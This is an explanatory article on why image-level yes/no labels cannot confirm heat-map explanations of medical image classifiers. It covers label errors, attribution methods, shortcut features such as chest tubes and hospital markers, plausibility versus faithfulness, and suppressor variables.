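# Testing explanations of medical image classifiers when the data carry only yes/no disease labels

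## Disease labels, image classifiers and heat maps

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each disease on its list. Users read the number as the probability that the disease is present. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which calculate these numbers in many steps using millions of adjustable values called weights. The weights are set by training on example images, not by rules that a doctor wrote. Because the classifier doesn't explain its output, developers often add a heat map, a coloured overlay that scores each part of the image by its importance to the prediction. A clinician who sees red over the lower left lung will assume the prediction is based on something there.

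Whether it does is a factual question about the classifier that has to be tested. But many medical image datasets hold only image-level labels, which are yes/no records of whether a disease is present somewhere in an image, with no location. Developers can train a classifier on these labels and count its mistakes, but they cannot check a heat map against them.

### Training on a yes/no target

For one disease, the network reduces the image to a single raw score, the logit z, which may be any positive or negative number. The sigmoid function squeezes the logit into the range from 0 to 1, and the result is the prediction p:

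p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The label y is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent. Training penalises the gap between p and y with a quantity called binary cross-entropy loss:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the label is 1 and the network returns 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; if it returns 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The training software calculates how the loss would change with each weight, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole dataset, usually several times. If there is more than one disease, the software adds or averages the losses.

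*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Stanford chest X-ray dataset of that name and described networks trained this way on 14 observations: 12 pathologies, "support devices" (tubes, pacemakers and the like) and "no finding". The networks took images of 320 by 320 pixels, or about 100,000 pixel values, and output 14 numbers. The loss was computed from those numbers and the labels, with no term for position in the image.

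A classifier's answers are easy to score. The test set had 500 studies (a study is one examination, with one or more images), and the majority vote of five radiologists served as the truth. The final model reached an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) of 0.97 for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, and 0.85 for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.97 is very good, but it does not depend on what the heat maps look like.

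### Why the labels carry no location

Image-level labels are common because hospitals already have a radiologist's report on nearly every past X-ray, and software can search those reports for diseases. A report may mention "the left lung base", but it doesn't outline the diseased area. *Weakly Supervised Medical Diagnosis and Localization from Multiple Resolutions* (Yao, Prosky and colleagues, 2018) attributes the scarcity of location data to this lack of outlines in reports and to the great deal of time and money it takes to have specialists draw them by hand.

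The CheXpert labeller, for example, extracts labels from the "Impression" section of a report, where the radiologist sums up the key findings. It searches this section for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled, then classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain by matching rules against the grammar of the sentence. It checks for phrases of uncertainty first, because a rule for "exclude" would otherwise classify "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall) as negative. Finally, it combines the mentions of each finding into one label. The label is positive if any mention is positive, and uncertain if no mention is positive but at least one is uncertain. If the report doesn't mention the finding, the label stays blank.

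A yes/no label partly reflects a later decision about how to count uncertain cases. In the CheXpert training set, 4,576 studies have a positive label for pneumonia and 15,658 have an uncertain one. Irvin and colleagues tried several ways of handling the uncertain cases, including dropping them, counting them all as negative and counting them all as positive. For atelectasis, counting them as positive rather than negative raised the AUC on the validation set from 0.811 to 0.858.

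This process yields more labels than any team of specialists could produce. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, count 223,414 CheXpert training images from 64,540 patients. CheXlocalize, the companion dataset in which radiologists outlined the findings, has 902 images: 234 for validation and 668 for testing, all separate from the training images. There are nearly 250 training images for each image with outlines, and the outlines cover only 10 of the 14 labels. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, describe two other datasets in which software also extracted the disease labels from reports: MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital, with 377,110 images, and ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health, with 112,120.

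### Errors in the labels

The software that extracts disease labels from radiology reports can misread them. Rafferty and Rajan reprint a MIMIC-CXR report that ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", which the software labelled as pneumonia. They also asked two radiologists to check the labels of 120 CheXpert images, 20 for each of six labels. One radiologist agreed with 49% of the labels and the other with 50%. For pneumonia, the figures were 35% and 15%. The sample is small, and because it holds equal numbers of each label, common or rare, these results don't give an error rate for CheXpert as a whole. Misread reports appear to be a cause of the errors. At least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 of the images, and in 64 of those cases the text of the original report supported the radiologist.

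Language models can now catch many such errors. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels in a Large-Scale Chest CT* (2026), GPT-5.4 relabelled 24,434 reports from CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans. Its labels matched the existing ones in 96.4% of instances. A radiologist reviewed 97 of the disagreements and agreed with GPT-5.4 in 72.

Even a correctly read report can differ from the image. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) compared labels that a radiologist took from reports with labels that other radiologists took from the corresponding images. The average Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how uncertain cases were treated. One reason for the disagreement is that a radiologist who writes "decreased pulmonary edema" knows the patient's earlier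 X-rays, while someone who sees only the current image may find no edema in it. Another is that radiologists in intensive care often leave an enlarged heart out of the report because it is not what the doctors need to know that day.

The newest measurement gives similar results. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), radiologists labelled 650 studies from Cambridge twice, once from the image alone and once from the report alone. Of 794 findings that they marked positive on the image, 469 (59%) were negative in the report labels. Of 618 that were positive in the report labels, 245 (40%) were negative on the image. Radiologists labelled the reports without software, so an automatic labeller cannot have caused these gaps. The image labels can also be unreliable. Two radiologists who labelled the same images for atelectasis reached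 a kappa of only 0.15.

When a positive label is false, training still pushes the network to raise its prediction for that image, even though the image has no correct region for a heat map to cover.

### How attribution methods compute a heat map

An attribution method computes a heat map from a model and an image. The methods below work on a trained classifier and need no location labels. This is why they are popular in medicine, but it also means that a user gets a map even when no one can check it.

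The simplest method, **plain gradients**, measures how much the logit z would change if one pixel became very slightly brighter. This is the gradient ∂z/∂xᵢ, where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. The procedure that computes gradients for training can compute it for all pixels at once, and the map usually shows its absolute value. The maps tend to look like scattered dots. They can also miss a feature that raises the logit. If a white patch in the lung has already pushed the logit as high as it will go, making the patch slightly brighter changes nothing, so its gradient is close to zero, even though removing the patch would lower the logit.

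**Integrated gradients.** This method deals with the blind spot by following the gradient along a path. It starts from a baseline image x′, often a completely black one, and blends it step by step into the real image x, adding up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂z/∂xᵢ at the image x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

α runs from 0 (baseline) to 1 (real image), and software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. The scores satisfy completeness, meaning they add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline. Someone has to choose the baseline, however, and with a black one, any fully black pixel gets a score of exactly zero because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. This can affect the scores for a pneumothorax, which is air and so looks dark on an X-ray.

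**Grad-CAM.** The name is short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. Many image networks end in a stack of feature maps, coarse grids in which each cell records how strongly some learned pattern occurs in that part of the image. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the logit with respect to each feature map and averages it over the grid, which gives one weight per map. It then adds up the maps with those weights:

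heat map = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ)

where Aₖ is the k-th feature map and wₖ its weight. The maximum with zero keeps only the evidence in favour of the disease. Software then stretches the result to the size of the X-ray. The grid may have only ten or so cells on a side, so the output is a smooth blob and never a sharp contour. Irvin and colleagues used Grad-CAM for the heat maps in the CheXpert paper, and it remains one of the most common choices in radiology.

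In **occlusion**, the user covers one square of the image with uniform grey, runs the classifier again and records how far the output falls from its value for the intact image. The user then repeats this with the square in each other position. Moving a 40-pixel square across a 320-pixel image without overlap takes 64 extra runs, and each run fills in one tile of the map. Occlusion needs no gradients, so it works on any classifier, including one whose weights the user cannot see. But an X-ray with a grey square in it is unlike anything in the training data, so some of the change in the output may come from the square itself rather than from hiding what is under it.

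These methods variously measure a slope at one point, a sum of slopes along a path, a weighted sum of internal patterns, or a drop in the output, so they can give conflicting maps for the same prediction by the same model. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, warns that this happens more often than clinicians expect, and that it is wrong to respond by picking the map that fits one's clinical intuition.

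### What it means that a model "attends to" something

People who use heat maps often say that the model attends to, or looks at, a region of the image. Since every pixel enters the calculation, this can only mean that the prediction depends on that region more than on others. A heat map is one attempt to estimate that dependence.

"Attention" is also the technical name for a component of transformers, a family of networks that cut an image into patches. At each layer, a transformer updates its description of every patch by taking a weighted average over the patches, and the attention weights are the weights in that average. Each layer has several sets of these weights, and in an ordinary classifier they are the same whether the user wants to explain the output for pneumonia or for a fracture. A patch can have a large attention weight and almost no effect on the pneumonia logit, because later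 layers may discard what it contributed. A picture of the raw weights is therefore not an attribution, although some attribution methods use the weights in their calculations.

These maps can be judged on plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what a human expert would point to. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model's prediction depends on. An explanation can have one without the other, because classifiers sometimes rely on shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the label in the dataset but are not signs of the disease. The standard example is a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax, so tubes often appear in images labeled positive for it.

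Suppose a chest X-ray from the CheXpert training set is labelled positive for pneumonia. The classifier returns 0.82, and Grad-CAM highlights the left lung. The prediction matches the label, so the case counts as a success. The infection may be in the left lung and the classifier may have detected it there, or the infection may be in the right lung. The prediction may also depend on a text marker near the shoulder that the heat map doesn't highlight, or the labeller may have misinterpreted a sentence in the radiology report and both lungs are clear. The label is "yes" in all of these cases. CheXlocalize doesn't help either, because pneumonia is not among the ten findings it outlines, so a user has nothing in the dataset to check the heat map against.

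## Why a yes/no label cannot confirm an explanation

One X-ray labelled "yes" doesn't show whether a classifier detected an infection or a text marker. Ten thousand labelled X-rays are much better evidence that the classifier is accurate, but they may be no better as evidence of what it relies on, because developers calculate accuracy by comparing only its answers with the labels.

### What the scores depend on

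Every score that a developer can calculate from image-level labels has the form

score = S(p₁, …, pₙ; y₁, …, yₙ)

where pᵢ is the prediction for test image i and yᵢ is its label. Accuracy is the share of images for which pᵢ falls on the correct side of a threshold. The AUC depends on how the predictions for positive images rank against those for negative ones. The images and the classifier's weights do not appear in the formula, and they affect the score only through the predictions.

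Two classifiers can return the same prediction for every test image even though one relies on the lung and the other on a shortcut. They then get the same score, whichever S the developer chooses. A larger test set helps only if it contains images on which the two classifiers disagree. Even then, their scores may match, because they can make the same number of mistakes on different patients. In *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023) note more generally that several explanations may be compatible with good results, but the model uses only one of them.

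Researchers also cannot score a heat map directly against the label, because the label gives no location. If the label is "no", the image has no diseased region to compare with the heat map, but the classifier still calculated its low prediction from something in the image.

Wienholt and colleagues trained two classifiers on CheXpert, a standard network and a version that scores 64 patches of the image separately and averages the results. Their mean AUCs were nearly identical, at 0.908 and 0.907. The hit rates, which measure how often the peak of a heat map falls inside a radiologist's outline, were 0.376 for Grad-CAM on the standard network and 0.485 for the patch scores. Finding this difference required the outlines. A higher hit rate is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful.

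### An invented example with chest tubes

In an invented example, a test set has 1,000 chest X-rays, 200 of which show a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Chest tubes appear in 180 of these 200 images and in 40 of the other 800. One classifier detects only tubes and returns "pneumothorax" whenever a tube is present. Another detects the collapsed lung itself, with a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of the patients who have the disease) and a specificity of 95% (it clears 95% of those who don't). Its error rates are the same with and without a tube.

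| Group | Images | Tube detector correct | Lung detector correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, tube | 180 | 180 | 162 |
| Pneumothorax, no tube | 20 | 0 | 18 |
| No pneumothorax, tube | 40 | 0 | 38 |
| No pneumothorax, no tube | 760 | 760 | 722 |
| All | 1,000 | 940 | 940 |

Both classifiers are right 94% of the time. The tube detector flags 180 of the 200 patients with the disease and 40 of the 800 without it, so it also has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Any other measure based on these counts is the same for both classifiers, including the AUC, which is 0.925 if each returns only "yes" or "no".

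But the 20 patients with a pneumothorax and no tube are the ones who still need treatment. The tube detector finds none of them, and the lung detector finds 18. This difference can't be seen from the disease label alone, but a second yes/no label, "tube present", is enough to split the test set into the four groups in the table without drawing outlines on the images.

The choice of score still matters after the split. Of the 780 images without a tube, the tube detector gets 97% right and the lung detector 95%, so the wrong classifier has the higher accuracy, because 760 of the 780 patients don't have a pneumothorax. Measuring sensitivity would reveal the tube detector's failure. Another remedy is a test set with equal numbers of images in all four groups, on which the tube detector would be right 50% of the time and the lung detector 92.5%. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*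 (2026) uses such test sets to study the tube shortcut in CheXpert and in SIIM-ACR, a public pneumothorax dataset.

### Chest tubes in real datasets

Real tubes are a weaker clue than the invented ones, but still a strong one. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, used 4,758 images from SIIM-ACR, half of them with a pneumothorax. Tubes appeared in 1,753 of the 2,379 positive images and 266 of the 2,379 negative ones. A rule that checked only for a tube would be right on 81% of the images and have an AUC of 0.81. The eight large pretrained networks in the study, with only a simple final layer trained for the task, had AUCs from 0.870 to 0.964. These are higher than the tube rule's, but an overall AUC doesn't show how much of the result comes from tubes. To find out, Li and colleagues compared images with and without tubes among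 the smallest pneumothoraces, and concluded that the networks used tubes as a shortcut.

This kind of comparison goes back at least to *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), which found far worse performance on pneumothorax cases without a tube than the overall results suggested. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2019 paper's AUCs as 0.940 with tubes and 0.770 without. Newer models that learn from images paired with text show a similar pattern. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), all but one did better on images with tubes, by 0.09 to 0.30 on an adjusted measure of precision and recall.

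Tube labels can also help explain a performance gap between the sexes. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a pneumothorax classifier that performed significantly differently on men and women in CheXpert (p < 0.001). The proportion of images with tubes also differed between the sexes. When the researchers balanced the data by tube presence, the performance difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1), and they attributed a large part of the original gap to the tube shortcut.

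Comparing AUCs between the groups can mislead, however, if the analyst also splits the negative images by tube. In the invented example, the tube detector gives the same answer for every image within a group, so its AUC is 0.5 in both groups. The AUCs match even though the classifier is useless in each group. A better sign of the shortcut is that the AUC for all images together, 0.925, is far above the AUC in either group.

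Pedersen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal features of MedCLIP, one of these image-and-text models, and tested them on ChestX-ray14, the dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). For pneumothorax, the AUC was 0.840 with tubes, 0.812 without and 0.839 overall. These AUCs are weak evidence that the classifier uses tubes as a shortcut. The researchers base their case for a shortcut mainly on the rise in the classifier's confidence in the later layers of the network, which is indirect evidence. The AUCs don't rule out a shortcut either, because the tube labels were unreliable. A program had labelled the tubes in the negative images, and when the researchers looked at five standout images from their datasets, three had a visible tube but were labelled "no drain". Such errors mix the two groups and can hide a real difference between them.

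### Pneumonia and the hospital

A classifier can also use the hospital where an X-ray was taken as a shortcut. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from two hospital systems, the NIH Clinical Center and Mount Sinai in New York. They tested them on new X-rays from both systems and on 3,807 X-rays from a third system in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

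The network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test set, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on the NIH images alone, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The combined figure is higher than the figure for either hospital because the AUC compares pairs of one positive and one negative image. In the combined set, most of these pairs have a positive image from Mount Sinai and a negative one from NIH, so a network can rank them correctly by recognising the hospital. When Zech and colleagues ranked the images only by their hospital's average pneumonia rate, without using the images' content, they got an AUC of 0.861.

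A network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. Heat maps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the tokens would not have removed the shortcut, because most of the image also revealed the hospital. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, on average about 36 of the 49 were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

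A network can recognise the hospital, but this does not prove that the pneumonia classifier did. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
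| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the network did on the combined test set, but this advantage disappeared in Indiana. A developer who had only the combined test set would have preferred the network that did worst in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia; the 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 0.552 to 0.730. But the rise in the middle column is large and well measured, and the experiment changed only the link between hospital and disease. The rise is therefore stronger evidence of a shortcut than an ordinary drop in performance at a new hospital.

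An ordinary drop in performance at a new hospital can have other causes. Mount Sinai's labels, for example, marked pneumonia as present even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility, so part of any gap may come from hospitals defining "yes" differently. Not every comparison showed a drop. Networks trained at a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as they did at that hospital.

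### COVID-19 and the source of the image

In the pneumonia study, the hospital strongly predicted the label. In the first COVID-19 datasets, the image source often predicted it perfectly, because developers took all the positive images from one source and all the negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this set-up in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays that other researchers had gathered from scientific papers and websites, and the negatives came from ChestX-ray14. A classifier could label every image correctly by detecting which collection it belonged to. They called this worst-case confounding. Janizek explained to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that methods for correcting weaker associations fail when the association is perfect.

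The classifiers did well on new images from the same two sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers then trained classifiers on the Spanish data, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative images came from the same region. These classifiers also did well on their own data and badly on the other dataset.

DeGrave and colleagues considered other reasons for the drop. Simpler models, which might have been less prone to shortcuts, did no better. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labelled positive may have had no visible signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray. The drop remained when they counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted such signs.

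The researchers then edited images to test particular shortcuts that heat maps had suggested. The heat maps had highlighted the letters that mark left and right, so the researchers swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image. The logit for COVID-19 fell by 5.63 in the positive image and rose by 13.85 in the negative one. A rise of 13.85 multiplies the odds by about a million. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and the markers had a significantly larger effect. In another image, they moved the patient's shoulders into the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images, and the logit rose by 6.57. The published numbers are for individual images, so they don't show the average effect, but they show that the output of these classifiers can depend heavily on something that has nothing to do with the lungs.

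### Where testing at another hospital falls short

A test at another hospital still uses only yes/no labels, so it can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If either is linked to COVID-19 at both hospitals, a classifier can use it and keep its score. Differences in how patients were positioned also carried over between the datasets. Since half of the performance had already disappeared, and some of the rest could come from shortcuts like these, they concluded that only a minority of the original performance came from real signs of the disease. They did not measure that share directly.

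Chest tubes are a particularly bad case because doctors everywhere use them to treat pneumothorax, so the tube detector from the invented example could do well at one hospital after another. Zech and colleagues warned that a classifier that exploits common medical practice may generalise well and still be of little use to doctors. In an emergency department, the tube detector might miss a pneumothorax because nobody has put in a tube yet.

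### Other uses of yes/no labels

Researchers can also use labels to test a dataset for shortcuts before training a disease classifier on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one possible shortcut, such as the sharpness or contrast of an image. If a network's output separates the COVID-19 images from the others significantly better or worse than chance, the dataset contains that shortcut. The study found the sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A classifier trained on COVIDx may or may not use these shortcuts.

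Developers can also remove the regions that a heat map marks as important, retrain the classifier on the altered images and use the labels to measure how much accuracy it loses.

Retraining scores the heat map itself. The other label-based tests in this section evaluate a classifier or a dataset, and so test a heat map only indirectly. For example, a heat map that highlights only the lung is suspect if the classifier fails on patients without a tube. Passing that test does not confirm the heat map, because the classifier may have detected the disease in one part of the lung while the map highlights another.

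Subgroup tests also work only if someone has recorded the right feature. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that these tests miss failures linked to image properties that nobody entered in the clinical records. Zech and colleagues found such a property at Mount Sinai. A network could tell X-rays from the emergency department and the inpatient wards apart with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

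## Three meanings of a correct explanation

Before testing a heat map, a researcher has to choose what it should match. It could match disease location, the place in the image where the disease is visible. It could match label information, the features that tend to differ between images labelled "yes" and those labelled "no". Or it could match model dependence, the features that, when altered, change the output of the classifier being explained.

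All three meanings can apply to the same pixels. If a classifier detects a pneumothorax from the edge of the collapsed lung, that edge is where the disease is visible, it differs between positive and negative images, and the output depends on it. The three meanings apply to different pixels in a more elaborate version of the invented tube detector. A tube appears as a bright line, but its brightness varies with the exposure of the X-ray, so the classifier also measures the brightness of an empty corner and adjusts its threshold to match. In this example, exposure is unrelated to whether the patient has a pneumothorax.

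| Part of the image | Disease visible there | Carries label information | Output depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the collapsed lung | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chest tube | No | Yes | Yes |
| Empty corner | No | No | Yes |

A heat map that highlights only the edge of the lung would satisfy a radiologist but misdescribe the classifier. A heat map of the tube and the corner would describe the classifier correctly, but the corner would not help the user work out who is ill. *MRxaI* (2023) reports a milder mismatch of this kind on real medical images. Every tool compared returned a set of pixels that was enough on its own to make the model output "yes", but some sets matched a clinician's outline better than others.

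Each meaning needs its own evidence. Disease location needs information from outside the classifier, usually a region marked by an expert. Label information is a property of the dataset, so a researcher can measure it without a classifier, by recording a feature in many images and testing whether it is associated with the label. Yes/no labels are enough for this if the feature means the same thing in every image, as "tube present" does, but not if the feature is a single pixel, which may show a rib in one patient and lung in the next. Model dependence needs experiments on the classifier, such as changing only the brightness of the corner and recording the output. These experiments need no labels and work on both correct and incorrect predictions.

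### Plausibility and faithfulness

Scoring a heat map against a region marked by an expert measures its plausibility. Its faithfulness is how accurately it shows what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two and should evaluate them separately. They wrote about programs that analyse text, but their arguments also apply to images.

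One argument is that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they wouldn't need the explanation. Human annotations don't solve this, because they record what the model should use rather than what it does use. For example, if the tube detector misses a pneumothorax because the patient has no tube, a heat map that covers the collapsed lung would score perfectly against a radiologist's outline, even though that region didn't affect the prediction.

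Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that an explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make fewer mistakes, although the highlights don't reflect how the model reached its answers.

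They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the user has no reason to doubt it. *Sensible AI* (2022) describes a medical example in which a model relies on spurious correlations and a radiologist with a plausible heat map doesn't try to interpret it accurately. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) still lists plausibility as a requirement, because clinicians can use an implausible explanation as a sign that the prediction may be wrong. This only works if the heat map is faithful, since a method that always highlights the lungs gives no warning when the classifier has used something else.

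Faithfulness is harder to define than plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg found no standard formal definition, only tests that rest on three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

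The assumption about two models is false for any limited test set, because a lung detector and a shortcut detector can agree on every image in it. Heat maps depend on the assumption about independent contributions, which Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse. They expect every explanation method to fail in some cases, because explanations simplify the model and lose information. They therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, instead of rejecting it because of a single counterexample.

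### How a feature without information improves a prediction

The empty corner in the invented classifier is a suppressor. It carries no information about the label by itself, but it helps the classifier remove noise from a feature that does. Stefan Haufe and others used a small linear example in 2014 to show how suppressors distort the reading of a model, and Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, calculated what common explanation methods return for a version of it. (XAI is short for explainable AI.)

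The label Y is +1 or −1, equally often, and the model receives two features:

X₁ = Y + H₁
X₂ = H₂

H₁ and H₂ are normally distributed noise terms with mean zero, variances 0.8 and 0.5, and correlation 0.8. X₁ could be the brightness of a spot where the disease shows, and X₂ the brightness of an empty corner. A longer exposure changes both. X₂ consists only of noise that is independent of Y, so guessing Y from X₂ alone is no better than a coin toss.

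X₂ does reveal part of the noise in X₁, however, so a model can subtract some multiple k of it:

X₁ − kX₂ = Y + (H₁ − kH₂)

The covariance of the two noise terms is 0.8 × √0.8 × √0.5 ≈ 0.506, so the variance of the remaining noise is

0.8 − 2 × 0.506k + 0.5k²

This is smallest at k = 0.506 / 0.5 ≈ 1.012, where it equals 0.288. The best linear model therefore gives X₁ a weight of 1 and X₂ a weight of −1.012. Wilming and colleagues scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1. Dividing both by √(1 + 1.012²) ≈ 1.423 gives

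f = 0.703 X₁ − 0.711 X₂

The model answers +1 if f is above zero, so the scaling doesn't affect its answers.

When Y is +1, the model is right if the noise in X₁ − kX₂ is greater than −1. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, this has probability Φ(1/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. By symmetry, the probability is the same when Y is −1. With X₁ alone, σ is √0.8 ≈ 0.894 and the accuracy is Φ(1.118) ≈ 86.8%. With both features, σ is √0.288 ≈ 0.537 and the accuracy is Φ(1.863) ≈ 96.9%.

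| What the model receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| X₂ alone | 50.0% |
| X₁ alone | 86.8% |
| X₁ and X₂ | 96.9% |
| X₁, and X₂ from a different, randomly chosen image | 80.9% |

The last row uses the two-feature model without retraining. The X₂ of another image is unrelated to the noise in X₁, so subtracting it adds noise. The variance rises to 0.8 + 1.024 × 0.5 = 1.312, and the accuracy is Φ(0.873).

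For example, suppose a healthy patient (Y = −1) has an X-ray with a short exposure, which makes the image brighter, so that H₁ is 1.4 and H₂ is 1.2. X₁ is then 0.4, and a model with only that feature would wrongly predict +1. The two-feature model corrects this error because it computes 0.703 × 0.4 − 0.711 × 1.2 ≈ −0.57 and so predicts −1.

The weight on X₂ is slightly larger in magnitude than the weight on X₁, even though X₂ contains no information about Y. Keeping only the highest-scoring features doesn't help either. With a correlation of −0.8 and variances of 1 and 0.15, the weight on X₂ is more than twice the weight on X₁.

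*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a clinical example. A disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of a marker for it differs between the sexes. The best model uses the patient's sex to subtract the right baseline. A clinician who learns that sex influenced the prediction might wrongly conclude that one sex has a higher risk.

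### The statistical association property

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) turn label information into a formal requirement in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. An attribution method has the statistical association property if every feature it gives a non-zero score, beyond what chance would produce, is statistically associated with the label. In the worked example, a method with this property must give X₂ a score of zero.

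Many popular methods do not. Haufe and colleagues list plain gradients, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, deep Taylor decomposition, counterfactual explanations, permutation feature importance and partial dependence plots. They also list LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, and Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all combinations of the other features. They do not list Grad-CAM.

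Both gradient methods show this failure. The gradient of a linear model is its set of weights, so plain gradients give X₂ a score of −0.711 for every patient. Integrated gradients multiply each weight by the feature's difference from the baseline. With a baseline of zero, they give the healthy patient above scores of 0.28 for X₁ and −0.85 for X₂.

Some methods, such as the activation pattern, do give X₂ a score of zero. The activation pattern scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which for X₂ is 0.703 × 0.506 − 0.711 × 0.5, or zero apart from rounding. Such methods succeed because they use the statistics of the data as well as the model. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the approach beyond linear models, and Haufe and colleagues report gains for this line of work on benchmarks with non-linear data.

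They conclude more broadly that faithfulness alone is not enough to diagnose models or data. A common faithfulness test, pixel flipping, removes a feature and measures how much worse the model performs. In the worked example, removing X₂ raises the model's mean squared error from 0.23 to 0.48, so a method that highlights X₂ scores well. Highlighting X₂ describes the model correctly, but a user who wants to correct the model also has to know why it uses X₂. Here the noise in the two features is correlated, and X₂ cancels an error in X₁. If the features were independent, the same weights would mean that each supplied its own evidence about the label. The weights and the faithful heat map are identical in both cases, so a user can distinguish them only by examining the data.

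Haufe and colleagues discuss the example of a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using a link between sex and job performance or removing an irrelevant effect of sex from another feature, and a regulator would judge these two uses very differently.

The mathematics of the example is sound, but the proof covers only a linear model with two features and doesn't show how often suppressors matter in medical images. Wilming and colleagues note in their theoretical analysis that real suppressors will sometimes have some correlation with the label, and that it is unclear what score they should receive in that case.

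The example also complicates a common way of sorting tests. In the catalogue of evaluation methods maintained by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, human annotations test plausibility, while a known data-generating process can test fidelity (faithfulness). According to the catalogue, such comparisons assume that an accurate model uses the intended features. In this example, X₁ is the only informative feature according to the data-generating process, but the most accurate model uses both features. An explanation that reports only X₁ therefore correctly identifies the feature that carries information about the label but misses the model's dependence on the other feature.

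### The case for reporting X₂

The opposing view is that an explanation of a model should report X₂ because the model uses it. If a hospital starts cropping its X-rays and the empty corner disappears, the classifier's accuracy will fall, and users could not have foreseen this from a heat map that left out the corner. The view also follows from Jacovi and Goldberg's rule that a test of faithfulness should not depend on human ideas about what the model should do.

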